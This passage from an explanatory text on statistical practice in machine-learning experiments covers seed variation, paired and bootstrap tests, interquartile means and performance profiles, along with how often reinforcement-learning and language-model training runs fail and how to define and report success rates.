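Researchers can use $t$ and $\nu$ to calculate the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods perform equally. It is not the probability that the methods perform equally. They can also calculate a 95% confidence interval for the gap. If they repeated the whole experiment many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.

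Colas and colleagues illustrate the risk with two reinforcement learning algorithms that control Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. With five seeds each, one algorithm appeared better, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, but the two actually performed equally well. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive like this in one of 20 comparisons between equal methods on average, so more comparisons bring more false positives.

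Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, reported a more extreme case. They trained the same algorithm, TRPO, ten times on the same robot, changing only the seed. Then they split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave $t=-9.09$ and $p=0.0016$.

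Part of the explanation is that an unlucky split can produce a significant difference. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and roughly six of these splits will show a significant difference at the 5% level. But bad luck alone would rarely produce a $t$ of 9. If ten scores follow a bell curve, even comparing the best five with the worst five gives a $t$ of only about 4.

Clustering could produce the larger value. In reinforcement learning, some agents may find a much better way of moving than others, so scores gather around two levels. If most of the good runs land in one group, the spread within each group is small and the gap between the groups looks very large. Henderson and colleagues also averaged the test over the whole learning curve, which makes the result look stronger than it is. All points on a curve come from the same five runs, and a group ahead at one point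 will usually be ahead at the next, so thousands of points add little evidence beyond the five final scores.

### Pairing runs by seed

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend training both methods with the same set of seeds and comparing them seed by seed. If a seed that is lucky for one method is also lucky for the other, the luck cancels in the subtraction. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds, and equal spreads, the variance of a single difference is

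$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The number of pairs needed is therefore $1-\rho$ times the number of runs per method in the unpaired formula. If that formula gives 98 runs per method, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number to 49 pairs, while a correlation of zero would leave it at 98.

In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used pairing to test VEP-RL, a reinforcement learning method for models that answer questions about images. They compared it with DAPO, an existing method, starting both from the same 9-billion-weight model. The table gives the average percent accuracy over 14 benchmarks.

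| Seed | DAPO | VEP-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64 | 87.88 | 3.24 |
| 43 | 84.18 | 87.88 | 3.70 |
| 44 | 84.79 | 87.29 | 2.50 |

A paired t-test treats the three gains as three observations. Their average is 3.15 points and their standard deviation is 0.61, so the standard error is $0.61/\sqrt3=0.35$. Dividing the average by the standard error gives $t=9.0$. With two degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side of the average, from 1.64 to 4.65 points. The gain is well above zero, but three runs give only a rough estimate of its size.

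Welch's unpaired test on the same six scores gives a narrower interval, about 2.4 to 3.9, so pairing did not help here. The correlation between the two methods' scores is −0.69, and VEP-RL scored worst on the seed where DAPO scored best. Three pairs are far too few to show that the true correlation is negative, and it may well be zero. Even if it is zero, the paired test is at a disadvantage because it has only two degrees of freedom, while the unpaired test has about four and therefore a smaller multiplier, 2.78. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, because they expect it to do no harm. That is good advice for 30 runs, but with three, the lost degrees of freedom can widen the interval more than pairing narrows it. Researchers should also choose the test before they see the scores, so that they can't pick whichever gives the more favourable answer.

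Sharing a seed achieved little, which is not surprising. In this experiment, the seed set the order of the questions and the random numbers for sampling the model's answers. After the first few updates, the models trained with the two methods had different weights, so the same random numbers led to different answers. DAPO also filters out questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, so the two models were soon training on different questions at the same step.

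This is a general problem because training is unstable. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, a tiny change to one weight had the same effect as a new seed, and switching optimizers changes a run far more. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, also warn that one seed can affect two methods very differently. If the methods use different network designs, the same seed does not produce the same initial weights.

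Pairing works when the shared choice has a lasting effect on both methods. The clearest case is using a new split of training and test data for each pair of runs, because an unusually hard test set lowers both scores. Sharing initial weights may also help if they determine whether a network learns at all, as they did for the small digit classifier of Pham and colleagues.

### Few runs on many tasks

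The t-test relies on averages that roughly follow a bell curve, an assumption the bootstrap avoids. From $n$ scores, a program draws $n$ at random with replacement and calculates their average. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. To compare two methods, it resamples the runs of each and records the difference between their averages.

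The bootstrap works poorly with very few runs because it only resamples the observed scores. Three scores give 27 equally likely resamples, one of which is the lowest score repeated three times. That resample has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at the bottom, so the interval extends down to the lowest score and, by the same reasoning, up to the highest. Three draws from a symmetric distribution all fall on the same side of its centre a quarter of the time, so this nominal 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. For the three gains of VEP-RL, the interval would be 2.50 to 3.70 points, less than half as wide as the t-interval.

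In reinforcement learning, researchers usually have few runs but many tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that three to ten runs per task were typical, since five runs on each of 50 Atari games could take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. They recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task and calculates a summary over all tasks. With 26 games and three runs each, the bootstrap uses 78 scores instead of three.

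To check the method, Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 200 times on 26 games. They repeatedly drew a few of these runs, calculated a 95% interval from them, and counted how often it contained the value from all 200. The intervals were about as reliable as they should be with 10 runs per game, but too narrow with three. They describe only the games in the benchmark, because the procedure doesn't resample the games.

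The number of runs a comparison takes depends partly on how scores are summarized across tasks. Researchers usually scale scores on Atari games so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player. A few games with huge scores can dominate the mean, so many papers report the median over games. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each and found that it took 50 to 100 runs to estimate the median reasonably precisely. Their experiment also suggested that two of the algorithms rank in the opposite order from their published medians. The median was also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead over one of its competitors.

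They propose the interquartile mean (IQM) instead, which pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74, 75 and 76, the mean is 63.9 and the IQM is 72.5, the average of the four middle scores. The median depends only on the middle of the ranking, so scores of zero on nearly half the tasks would leave it unchanged. The IQM uses half of all scores, so such failures lower it, and it varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next.

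To compare the two summaries, Agarwal and colleagues artificially raised an algorithm's scores by a fixed percentage and checked how many runs it took to detect the improvement. With the median, it took 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. With the IQM, it took far fewer. But the IQM can hide failed runs. In the example with eight scores, the run that scored 0 doesn't affect it. If a training method fails in one run out of ten, the failure may hardly affect the IQM.

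A performance profile keeps the failures in view. For every possible score $\tau$, it shows the fraction of runs that did better. With $M$ tasks, $N$ runs per task and score $x_{m,n}$ for run $n$ on task $m$, the height of the curve is

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau]$$

where $\mathbf 1$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A run that fails completely lowers the left end of the curve, and one freakishly good run can raise the curve by at most $1/(MN)$ at any point. If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method is better at every level of performance. On benchmarks with many tasks the curves usually cross. In the standard Atari benchmark, for example, an algorithm called IQN had more runs than its rival Rainbow above twice the human score, but fewer above most lower thresholds.

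When Agarwal and colleagues added confidence intervals to published results, many claimed advances became doubtful. On six robot control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two methods are equal, so the right check is an interval for the difference between their averages. If two averages have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the averages are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.8.

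### How often does the better method win?

With enough runs, a statistical test will detect even a trivial difference. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore want a result to be meaningful as well as statistically significant, and they measure meaningfulness by the probability that a run of method A scores higher than a run of method B. A researcher estimates this probability from the fraction of paired runs in which A scores higher, and bootstraps the pairs to get a confidence interval.

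Their criterion has two conditions. The lower end of the interval must be above 0.5, so that noise alone is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end must be above a threshold $\gamma$, for which they suggest 0.75. The number of runs per method for this test is

$$n\ge\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\sqrt6\,(\gamma-\tfrac12)}\right)^2$$

Here $z_{1-\alpha}$ and $z_{1-\beta}$ are both 1.645, for a one-sided test with false positive and false negative rates of 5% each. A threshold of $\gamma=0.75$ then requires 29 runs, while a threshold of 0.55 would require more than 700.

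Bouthillier and colleagues compared decision rules in simulations based on their five tasks. Comparing one run of each method and requiring a gap as large as a typical published improvement (about two standard deviations) gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold reduced false positives to under 5% but missed about 90% of meaningful improvements. The probability criterion gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30%.

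If scores follow a bell curve, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a gain of about 0.95 standard deviations. With a gain of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5, the new method wins only 61% of the time, so the gain would not count as meaningful, however many runs confirmed it. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gain leads to a win 99.8% of the time. The criterion makes sense for someone who will train a single model and wants to know whether the new method is likely to help, but less sense when the variation between runs is mostly luck with a particular test set. In Jordan's image classification experiments, a method with a gain of 0.1 points would win about 68% of comparisons on the usual test set and fail the criterion, but it would win about 98% if one could measure true accuracy. The condition on the upper end of the interval is also easy to meet in a small experiment, because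 the interval is wide.

Agarwal and colleagues use a similar measure, the probability of winning averaged over many tasks. They calculated it on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, for pairs of algorithms where one had supposedly improved on the other. In several pairs, the supposedly better algorithm had only a 50–70% probability of winning, and in one pair it had a 40–50% probability.

### Is varying the seed enough?

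So far, repeating a run has meant changing the seed. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) objects to comparing methods this way. He considers the seed a hyperparameter like the learning rate. If researchers want to know which method can produce the best model, he recommends searching for a good seed along with the other settings, because averaging over seeds mixes in inferior models. If they want to compare all the models that two methods can produce, they should sample all the hyperparameters, because changing the seed alone yields a "small biased slice of the family".

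Bethard examined 85 papers on language processing that mentioned random seeds. He classed 48 as risky, 24 for using one fixed seed and 24 for comparing methods by varying only the seed.

Bouthillier and colleagues, writing before Bethard, also found that averaging over runs that differ only in their initial weights makes the result hardly more reliable, but they drew a different conclusion. They regard the hyperparameter search as part of the method, so ideally each repetition includes a new search rather than a random choice of settings. This seems closer to how people use training methods, since few would pick a learning rate at random. An average over random settings also depends heavily on the range they are drawn from, so a method could lose the comparison just because its range included more bad values.

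Ferrer and colleagues distinguish evaluating a finished system, where a lucky seed is not a problem, from evaluating a method, where it is. For methods, they suggest training with several seeds, bootstrapping the test set for each trained model, and pooling all the results into one interval. If the claim is meant to cover other training data, the training set has to vary too.

Whether searching for a good seed makes sense depends on the kind of training. Bethard's main examples are fine-tuned language models such as BERT, and the larger BERT model in Jordan's experiments did differ in quality from seed to seed. For Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, a search would mostly have picked seeds that scored well by chance. Bethard is right that comparing methods over seeds at one fixed setting can show only that one method is better at that setting, but showing even that takes several seeds.

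### When one run is all there is

The largest models are too expensive to train repeatedly, but researchers can sometimes use an estimate of the spread from other models. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) compared 54 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, by training a language model with 1.27 billion weights for each. They used additional seeds for only five tokenizers and combined the five variance estimates, giving more weight to those with more degrees of freedom. For averages over all languages, they treated a difference between two runs as real only if it was at least about twice the standard deviation of such differences, or about 2.8 times the standard deviation of a single run.

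For individual languages, Meister and colleagues used a much looser threshold of one standard deviation. Two runs of an identical configuration differ by more than that about 48% of the time, so a difference between two tokenizers that barely exceeds the threshold is almost no evidence that one is better.

Running each method once can reliably detect only large effects, even if the spread between runs is known exactly. With $n=1$, the sample-size formula requires a true gain of about four standard deviations for 80% power. If the spread is estimated from a few runs of the old method, the observed gap must also be larger to count as significant. At the 5% level, a single run of the new method must differ from the average of three old runs by about 5.0 times their standard deviation. With five old runs, this falls to 3.0 times, so it is worth repeating the older method, or whichever takes less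 compute, even if the other runs only once.

Xiao and colleagues, for example, repeated training on only one of their three models. In single runs on the other two, VEP-RL scored 3.66 and 3.27 points higher than DAPO. The six repeated runs have a pooled standard deviation of 0.33 points with four degrees of freedom, so a gap of up to about 1.3 points between two single runs could be noise. Both gains are well above that. But the calculation assumes the spread is the same for all three models and both methods. A new method that occasionally fails would violate this assumption, and one successful run can't rule out such failures.

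A researcher who has no estimate of the spread between runs can still resample the test questions and calculate an interval for the gap between the two trained models' scores. This interval can support the claim that one model answers such questions better than the other, but not the claim that its training method would produce the better model again with a new seed.

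## How often do reinforcement learning runs fail, and why?

The formulas for choosing the number of runs work best when scores scatter around an average. In reinforcement learning, scores often split into two groups because some runs master the task while others learn nothing or lose what they had learned. A run fails if it misses a success criterion that the experimenter set in advance. It diverges if its loss or weights grow without bound or become undefined. It collapses if it loses most of its performance after it had been learning and does not recover. Observed failure rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the task and settings.

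### The policy produces its own data

In reinforcement learning, a bad update also makes the next batch of training data worse. The network is a policy, which takes in a situation and gives a probability for each possible action, and it trains on the actions it took and the rewards that followed. When a bad update makes the policy act badly, the next batch contains few successes and gives the next update little useful information. In supervised learning, the training data don't depend on what the network does. If an update makes an image classifier worse, the next batch of photographs is just as informative, and its gradient usually pushes the weights back.

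An early lucky success makes the rewarded actions more likely, so the next batch contains more successes and the policy improves faster. Two runs that differ only in when they first receive a reward can therefore end with very different performance.

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, suggests that this loop is why reinforcement learning is so sensitive to the seed, and describes two runs that got stuck. In one, a policy was learning to move a simulated two-part arm to a target. The policy's initial random weights produced extreme forces, so the arm spun at high speed. To escape, the policy had to try several actions in a row that slowed the arm down, and it never did. In the other run, Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, was learning to move forward. Irpan's best guess is that random actions first showed that falling forward earned more than standing still,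 and that a hard push while falling then produced a backflip, which earned slightly more. After that, learning to move while lying on its back was easier than learning to get up and run.

Much of the later evidence concerns two algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO makes an action more likely when its outcome beats the prediction of a second network, the critic. It also clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, so that an update gains nothing by moving the ratio more than, say, 20% in the favored direction. GRPO, which is common for language models, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

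In symbols, let $\rho$ be the ratio of new to old probability and $A$ the advantage, meaning how much better an action turned out than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. GRPO typically uses the same expression, but calculates the advantage of answer $i$ from the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ of its group:

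$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

This formula makes early training depend heavily on luck. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers. There is a 66% chance ($0.95^8$) that all eight fail, in which case every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If exactly one answer succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, while each failed answer gets about −0.4. The gradient is therefore intermittent, and a few lucky answers determine its direction.

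### When a 30% failure rate counted as working

Irpan, then a robotics researcher at Google, tested his reimplementation of a published algorithm on Pendulum, one of the simplest control tasks. The policy receives three numbers that describe a pendulum and outputs one, the torque to apply. The reward rises steadily as the pendulum approaches upright, so even small improvements increase it. After fixing software bugs, Irpan trained ten times with the same hyperparameters and different seeds. Seven runs worked and three did not, and he commented that "a 30% failure rate counts as working."

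He found a similar rate in a paper on exploration that plotted results from ten seeds on Half-Cheetah with rarer rewards. The 25th percentile line stayed close to zero reward, so about a quarter of the runs had failed.

Ten runs of one algorithm on one task give only a rough failure rate, so the 30% figure should not be generalized to all reinforcement learning. Irpan's remark is more useful as a record of what practitioners accepted as normal in 2018. He also explained that these failures slow research because a failed run looks the same whether the cause is a bug, a bad hyperparameter or an unlucky seed. If supervised training did no better than chance in 30% of runs, he would be confident that the code had a bug.

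### Optimizers and learning rates

The learning rate is a likely cause of failed runs, because a step that is too long damages both the weights and the data that the policy collects next. In *Where Did My Optimum Go?*, Henderson, Romoff and Pineau (2018) tested ten optimizers on simulated robots with PPO and with A2C, a related algorithm that also uses a critic. They varied the learning rate and ran ten seeds in every experiment.

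Adam and three similar optimizers (RMSProp, AMSGrad and AdaMax) worked well only in a narrow range of low learning rates and diverged as the rate approached 0.01. Plain SGD and three others did poorly at low rates and improved at higher ones. SGD with Nesterov momentum, which corrects the accumulated direction at each step, was less sensitive to the learning rate than Adam. But with a well-chosen rate, Adam and the similar optimizers got better results on A2C than any Henderson and colleagues found for SGD with momentum.

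High momentum can also cause runs to fail. Henderson and colleagues fixed SGD's learning rate at 0.003 and varied the momentum factor, which sets how slowly old gradients fade, from 0.11 to 0.99. The usual value of 0.9 was close to the best in every case, but nearly all policies diverged as the factor approached 1. One possible reason is that the best update direction changes as the policy improves, so old gradients become misleading.

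Adam's failure rate in reinforcement learning means little without the learning rate. At 0.01, Adam would look unusable compared with SGD with momentum, but at a well-chosen lower rate it would often look better.

Even when two optimizers both work, one may be less consistent. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from an earlier paper by Yaremenko and colleagues. It compared Adam with RAdam, a variant that takes more cautious steps early in training. The researchers built 160 artificial control problems, working backwards from a chosen solution to each so that they knew its lowest possible cost. They trained PPO with Adam on 80 problems and with RAdam on the other 80, with everything else equal, and divided each policy's cost by the lowest possible cost.

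The variance of this ratio was about 2.59 times as large with one optimizer as with the other, so the standard deviation was about 1.6 times as large. An F-test, which compares two variances, gave a p-value of about 0.000017. The 2.59 figure alone doesn't show which optimizer was less consistent. The variance is also measured across problems rather than seeds, so it combines the luck of each run with how well the optimizer suits each problem. And the F-test assumes that scores follow a bell curve. A few very bad runs in one group could produce a large variance ratio, and the p-value would then overstate the evidence.

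### Failures in language-model training

Papers rarely report failed runs, so a research group's complete log is valuable. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) went through their training records and counted failures among the 74 runs that had reached at least 60 steps. These runs trained language models on mathematics with PPO or with the group's own variant, in which a critic trained earlier and then frozen judges the answers, so that training needs no answer key.

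Li and colleagues counted a run as failed if the model's entropy fell below 0.35 times its starting value or rose above 1.8 times that value. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In the first case, the model had become nearly certain of every token and had stopped exploring. In the second, its output was becoming more random.

The main difference between the runs was how often they reused each batch of answers. PPO usually takes several optimizer steps on the same batch so that it can generate new answers less often. Of the 29 runs that did this, 23 failed (79%), compared with 8 of the 45 runs that took one step per batch (18%).

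A plausible reason reuse is risky is that each step changes the policy, so the answers in the batch fit it less well at every further step. PPO's clipping should limit the damage, but it did not prevent most of these failures. Clipping can't explain why the runs with a single step per batch were stable, because the ratio $\rho$ is exactly 1 in those runs and clipping never takes effect. Li and colleagues attribute their stability to small steps, each averaged over many answers.

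Li and colleagues report that the runs also differed in starting model, maximum answer length (8,192 to 20,480 tokens), upper clipping limit and reward. The starting model and clipping limit are less likely to explain the failures, because runs with several steps per batch failed with three different starting models, and all eight of those that used the final recipe's clipping limit failed too.

Batch size and reward are harder to rule out. All 25 single-step runs with 1,024 answers per batch were stable. Of the other 20 single-step runs, 8 failed (40%), all of them with 256 or 512 answers per batch and a reward that the group later dropped. Of the 15 runs that took eight steps on batches of 256 answers, 12 failed. Reusing batches probably does harm, but the difference between the 79% and 18% failure rates also includes the effects of larger batches and a better reward.

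The count also depends on the criterion. Some runs count as stable even though their accuracy peaked and then fell, because their entropy stayed within the limits. The count excludes runs that ended before step 60, including all three that took 16 steps per batch. If the researchers stopped some of these because they were going badly, the true failure rate was higher.

The failures in *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) come from a planned experiment with five runs for most configurations. Li and Shi used GRPO to train language models to prove algebra theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One version of the reward counted only finished proofs, while the other also counted each step that reduced the number of goals left to prove. Most runs used Muon, a recent optimizer that evens out the size of each update across directions. A safeguard stopped any run whose entropy collapsed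 or whose gradients exploded, and the table counts these runs as diverged. The last column shows the average number of training iterations the surviving runs needed to prove 90% of the theorems.

| Weights | Reward | Optimizer | Diverged | Iterations to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | finished proof only | Muon | 1 of 5 | 7.0 |
| 4 billion | finished proof and progress | Muon | 0 of 5 | 4.4 |
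| 30 billion | finished proof only | Muon | 3 of 5 | 8.5 |
| 30 billion | finished proof and progress | Muon | 0 of 5 | 5.4 |
| 30 billion | finished proof only | AdamW | 0 of 5 | 19.2 |

With the larger model and no reward for progress, most Muon runs diverged. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, did not diverge but took more than twice as long as the two Muon runs that didn't either. Li and Shi suggest that rewarding progress stabilizes training because it produces a gradient even when no answer in the group is a complete proof. When only complete proofs were rewarded, about 16 of every 40 iterations produced no learning signal. Their explanation is consistent with GRPO's arithmetic, but with five runs per configuration, the differences in failure counts are uncertain.

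Li and Shi call these repetitions seeds, but they are independent reruns, because the software that generated the answers had no fixed seed. In an early pilot, a single run that rewarded progress reached its goal 2.4 times as fast as the alternative, but when they repeated the identical configuration, it was slower. In another pair of runs with the same reward and learning rate, one progressed smoothly to full success. In the other, the size of the gradient exceeded a billion and success fell to zero permanently.

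### Three seeds that collapsed together

Some failures are more predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a way of speeding up training in which one group of GPUs generates answers while another updates the model. The generating GPUs receive the new weights only once every $S$ updates, so between transfers the model learns from answers generated by an increasingly outdated copy of itself.

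Song and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, on school mathematics, and varied $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$. Every run was stable when the product $S\eta$ was 0.0000016 or less, and every run collapsed when it was 0.0000032 or more. A model that receives new weights half as often therefore needs about half the learning rate to stay stable.

The main experiments used one seed per configuration. To check whether the seed mattered, Song and colleagues repeated the runs of the larger model at $S=32$ with three seeds.

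| Learning rate | Seeds that collapsed | Updates before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| $10\cdot10^{-7}$ | 3 of 3 | 32, 32, 32 |
| $5\cdot10^{-7}$ | 3 of 3 | 64, 64, 64 |
| $2\cdot10^{-7}$ | 3 of 3 | 160, 160, 160 |
| $1\cdot10^{-7}$ | 3 of 3 | 320, 320, 320 |
| $0.5$ to $0.8\cdot10^{-7}$ (four rates) | 0 of 3 at each rate | none within 500 |

The agreement is a little less exact than it looks, because the measurements were 32 updates apart. At the highest learning rate, the collapse appeared at the first measurement. The lowest learning rate that led to collapse gives the best evidence, since all three seeds reached the tenth measurement before they failed. Their average rewards before the collapse also agreed to within 0.02.

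In every collapsing run, the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate was $3.2\cdot10^{-5}$. Song and colleagues explain both this rule and the agreement between seeds with a model of how the weights move. Outdated answers push the weights in a consistent direction, and training collapses once they have moved a certain distance $R$. If the drift per update is $v\eta$, this takes about

$$t\approx\frac{R}{v\eta}$$

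updates. The seed changes the order of the questions and the sampled answers, which adds random pushes with an average of zero. After $t$ updates, the drift has grown in proportion to $t$ but the random part only in proportion to $\sqrt t$, so the relative variation in collapse time shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. Each update also averages over 2,048 answers, which keeps the random part small from the start. The explanation fits the data, but the experiments did not measure the drift directly.

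A lower learning rate may only postpone the collapse. With a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a researcher who stopped after 300 updates would have reported three successful runs.

### Identical code, different outcomes

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, found the opposite pattern. They used 872 flights by human pilots to train a world model for a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action and what reward will follow. A planning program then steered the spacecraft. At every step, it used the world model to try out hundreds of 25-step action sequences and carried out the first action of the best one.

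Eight world models were trained with identical code and different seeds. In five of the eight runs, the landings first improved with training and later collapsed. The loss on held-out human flights improved throughout, so it gave no warning of the collapse.

With seed 12345, training collapsed on an NVIDIA RTX 3080 but not on an RTX 5090. The average landing score peaked at 99 and ended at −32 on the 3080, while on the 5090 it peaked at 168 and ended at 158. Rounding can differ between cards, so the same seed can produce different runs, and the collapse does not make 12345 a bad seed. Smolyanskiy and Shock could not establish which difference between the runs caused the different outcomes.

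The usual feedback loop can't explain these collapses, because the human flights stayed the same throughout training. The world model affected the spacecraft's flight only when the planner used it. Smolyanskiy and Shock tested whether the planner was steering toward situations that the human pilots had never met, where the model's predictions were poor. They measured how far the imagined flights strayed from the human data before the spacecraft touched the ground, and found no increase in any run. They also ruled out a restart of the optimizer in the middle of one run as the cause. World models for a simulated arm never collapsed with the same eight seeds, so the task matters even though it does not determine which runs fail.

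### Configuration or chance?

The difference between these two cases can be stated as a probability. Let $p_c$ be the fraction of runs with configuration $c$ that would fail if one could repeat it indefinitely. When the configuration decides, $p_c$ is close to 0 or 1. When chance decides, it lies somewhere in between. If a researcher tries several configurations equally often and the overall failure rate is $\bar p$, the variance of the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for success) splits into two parts:

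$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\operatorname{Var}(p_c)+\operatorname{mean}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

The variance in whether runs fail comes partly from differences between configurations and partly from luck within them. In Song and colleagues' repeated runs, 12 of 24 failed, and the three seeds for each configuration always had the same outcome, so the whole variance of 0.25 came from differences between configurations. Smolyanskiy and Shock's eight runs shared one configuration, so their whole variance of 0.23 came from luck. When Li and Shi's larger model was rewarded only for finished proofs, 3 of 5 runs failed with Muon and none with AdamW, so 0.09 of the variance came from the choice of optimizer and 0.12 from luck.

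These estimates are rough because each $p_c$ comes from only a few runs. If the true failure rate were 80%, there would still be about a 50% chance that all three runs failed. The matching collapse times are better evidence that the configuration caused the failures, because independent chance failures would be unlikely to happen at the same point.

Whether a configuration fails on no seeds, some seeds or all seeds can also depend on how close it is to a limit. In Song and colleagues' experiment, no seed failed at a learning rate of $0.8\cdot10^{-7}$ and all three failed at $10^{-7}$, so the range in which the seed could determine the outcome, if any, is narrow. That range may be much wider in other kinds of training. A researcher can find out by repeating a failed configuration with new seeds and then trying nearby settings.

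If all the repetitions at a setting fail, running more seeds there adds little. A useful report then gives the range of settings that work and the length of training, because a longer run might still collapse. Saying that a method fails in 50% of runs is misleading if half of the learning rates were too high for it. A comparison at a single learning rate may also show only that one method starts to fail at a lower learning rate than the other.

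If only some repetitions fail, a single run is weak evidence about the method, whether it succeeds or not. Researchers then have to report how many runs they started, how many failed and by what criterion, and they should include the failed runs in the results. They should also report the hardware and software versions, since these can change the outcome for a given seed. The failures in Li and colleagues' log can't be cleanly divided into the two kinds of failure, because the runs differed in their settings as well as by chance.

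Smolyanskiy and Shock withdrew a claim from the first version of their paper after it failed to hold across runs. They had reported, based on one run, that a statistic computed from the world model followed the rise and collapse of landing scores, with a correlation of −0.71, and could be used to pick a good checkpoint without any test flights. In the other runs, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.79.

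## How should a success rate be defined, measured and compared?

When some runs of a configuration work and others fail, a researcher can report the success rate, the fraction of all started runs that meet a criterion chosen beforehand. Many papers use the same phrase for a different quantity, the fraction of tasks that one trained model solves. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards decided by coin flips. Eight runs from one starting model produced models that solved 2.5%, 5%, 16%, 17.5%, 59%, 67.5%, 77% and 77.5% of 200 arithmetic problems. Each percentage is the accuracy of one trained model. If a run succeeds when its model solves at least half of the problems, the success rate is 4 out of 8.

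The average accuracy is 40%, and no run ended near it. A longer test would measure each model's accuracy more precisely, but the success rate would still come from only eight runs.

### What to fix before the first run

Measuring a success rate first requires a criterion for success. In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) used a task where success was unusually easy to tell from failure. Their networks received 100 numbers between 1 and 2, had to find out which of them to add up into two sums, and then had to add, subtract, multiply or divide the sums. Testing on numbers between 2 and 6 separated the networks that had found the rule from those that hadn't. A run therefore counted as successful if its error on the new range was below that of a nearly perfect solution, the correct formula with its weights off by 0.00001.

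Most tasks have no such natural threshold. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) instead counted a run as failed if its final accuracy was no better than always guessing the most common class. This criterion catches runs that learned nothing, but it counts a run one percentage point above that baseline as a success.

A success threshold can also be an absolute score or a gain over the starting model's score. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues, which used questions about invented people and cities, the starting model scored 66%. Four of eight runs ended at 50% or more, but two of those, at 59% and 63.5%, were below the starting score. Only the other two gained more than ten points. On the arithmetic problems, with a different starting model, four of eight runs gained more than ten points but none reached 50%.

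The researcher also has to decide when to check the criterion and how to mark the answers. Mao and colleagues started 96 runs from models in the middle stage of their training and tested each run every 100 steps. Thirty-five runs reached 50% on the arithmetic problems in at least one test, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. Those 15 passed under a lenient rule that allowed the answer to appear anywhere in the text, but none passed under a strict rule that required it on its own line in the requested format.

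The training budget matters because more steps can turn failures into successes. Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT on each with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. With as many steps as on the full data, no runs failed on two of the datasets and one run failed on the third. Comparing only at three passes would have made dataset size look like the cause of failures that came from stopping too early. More steps can also turn successes into failures. Song and colleagues had language-model runs that looked healthy for 300 updates and then collapsed.

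A success rate also needs a rule for crashed runs. If a power cut stops a run, the method did not cause the crash, and the researcher can continue from a saved checkpoint. A run that stops because its loss became undefined has failed. When the cause is unclear, the safest rule is to count the run as a failure, whichever method was used. Some teams rewind a run to an earlier checkpoint when the loss jumps. This is fair if rewinding is part of the method, but the repeated steps should then count towards the training budget, and the competing method should also be allowed to rewind.

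### One set of runs, four failure counts

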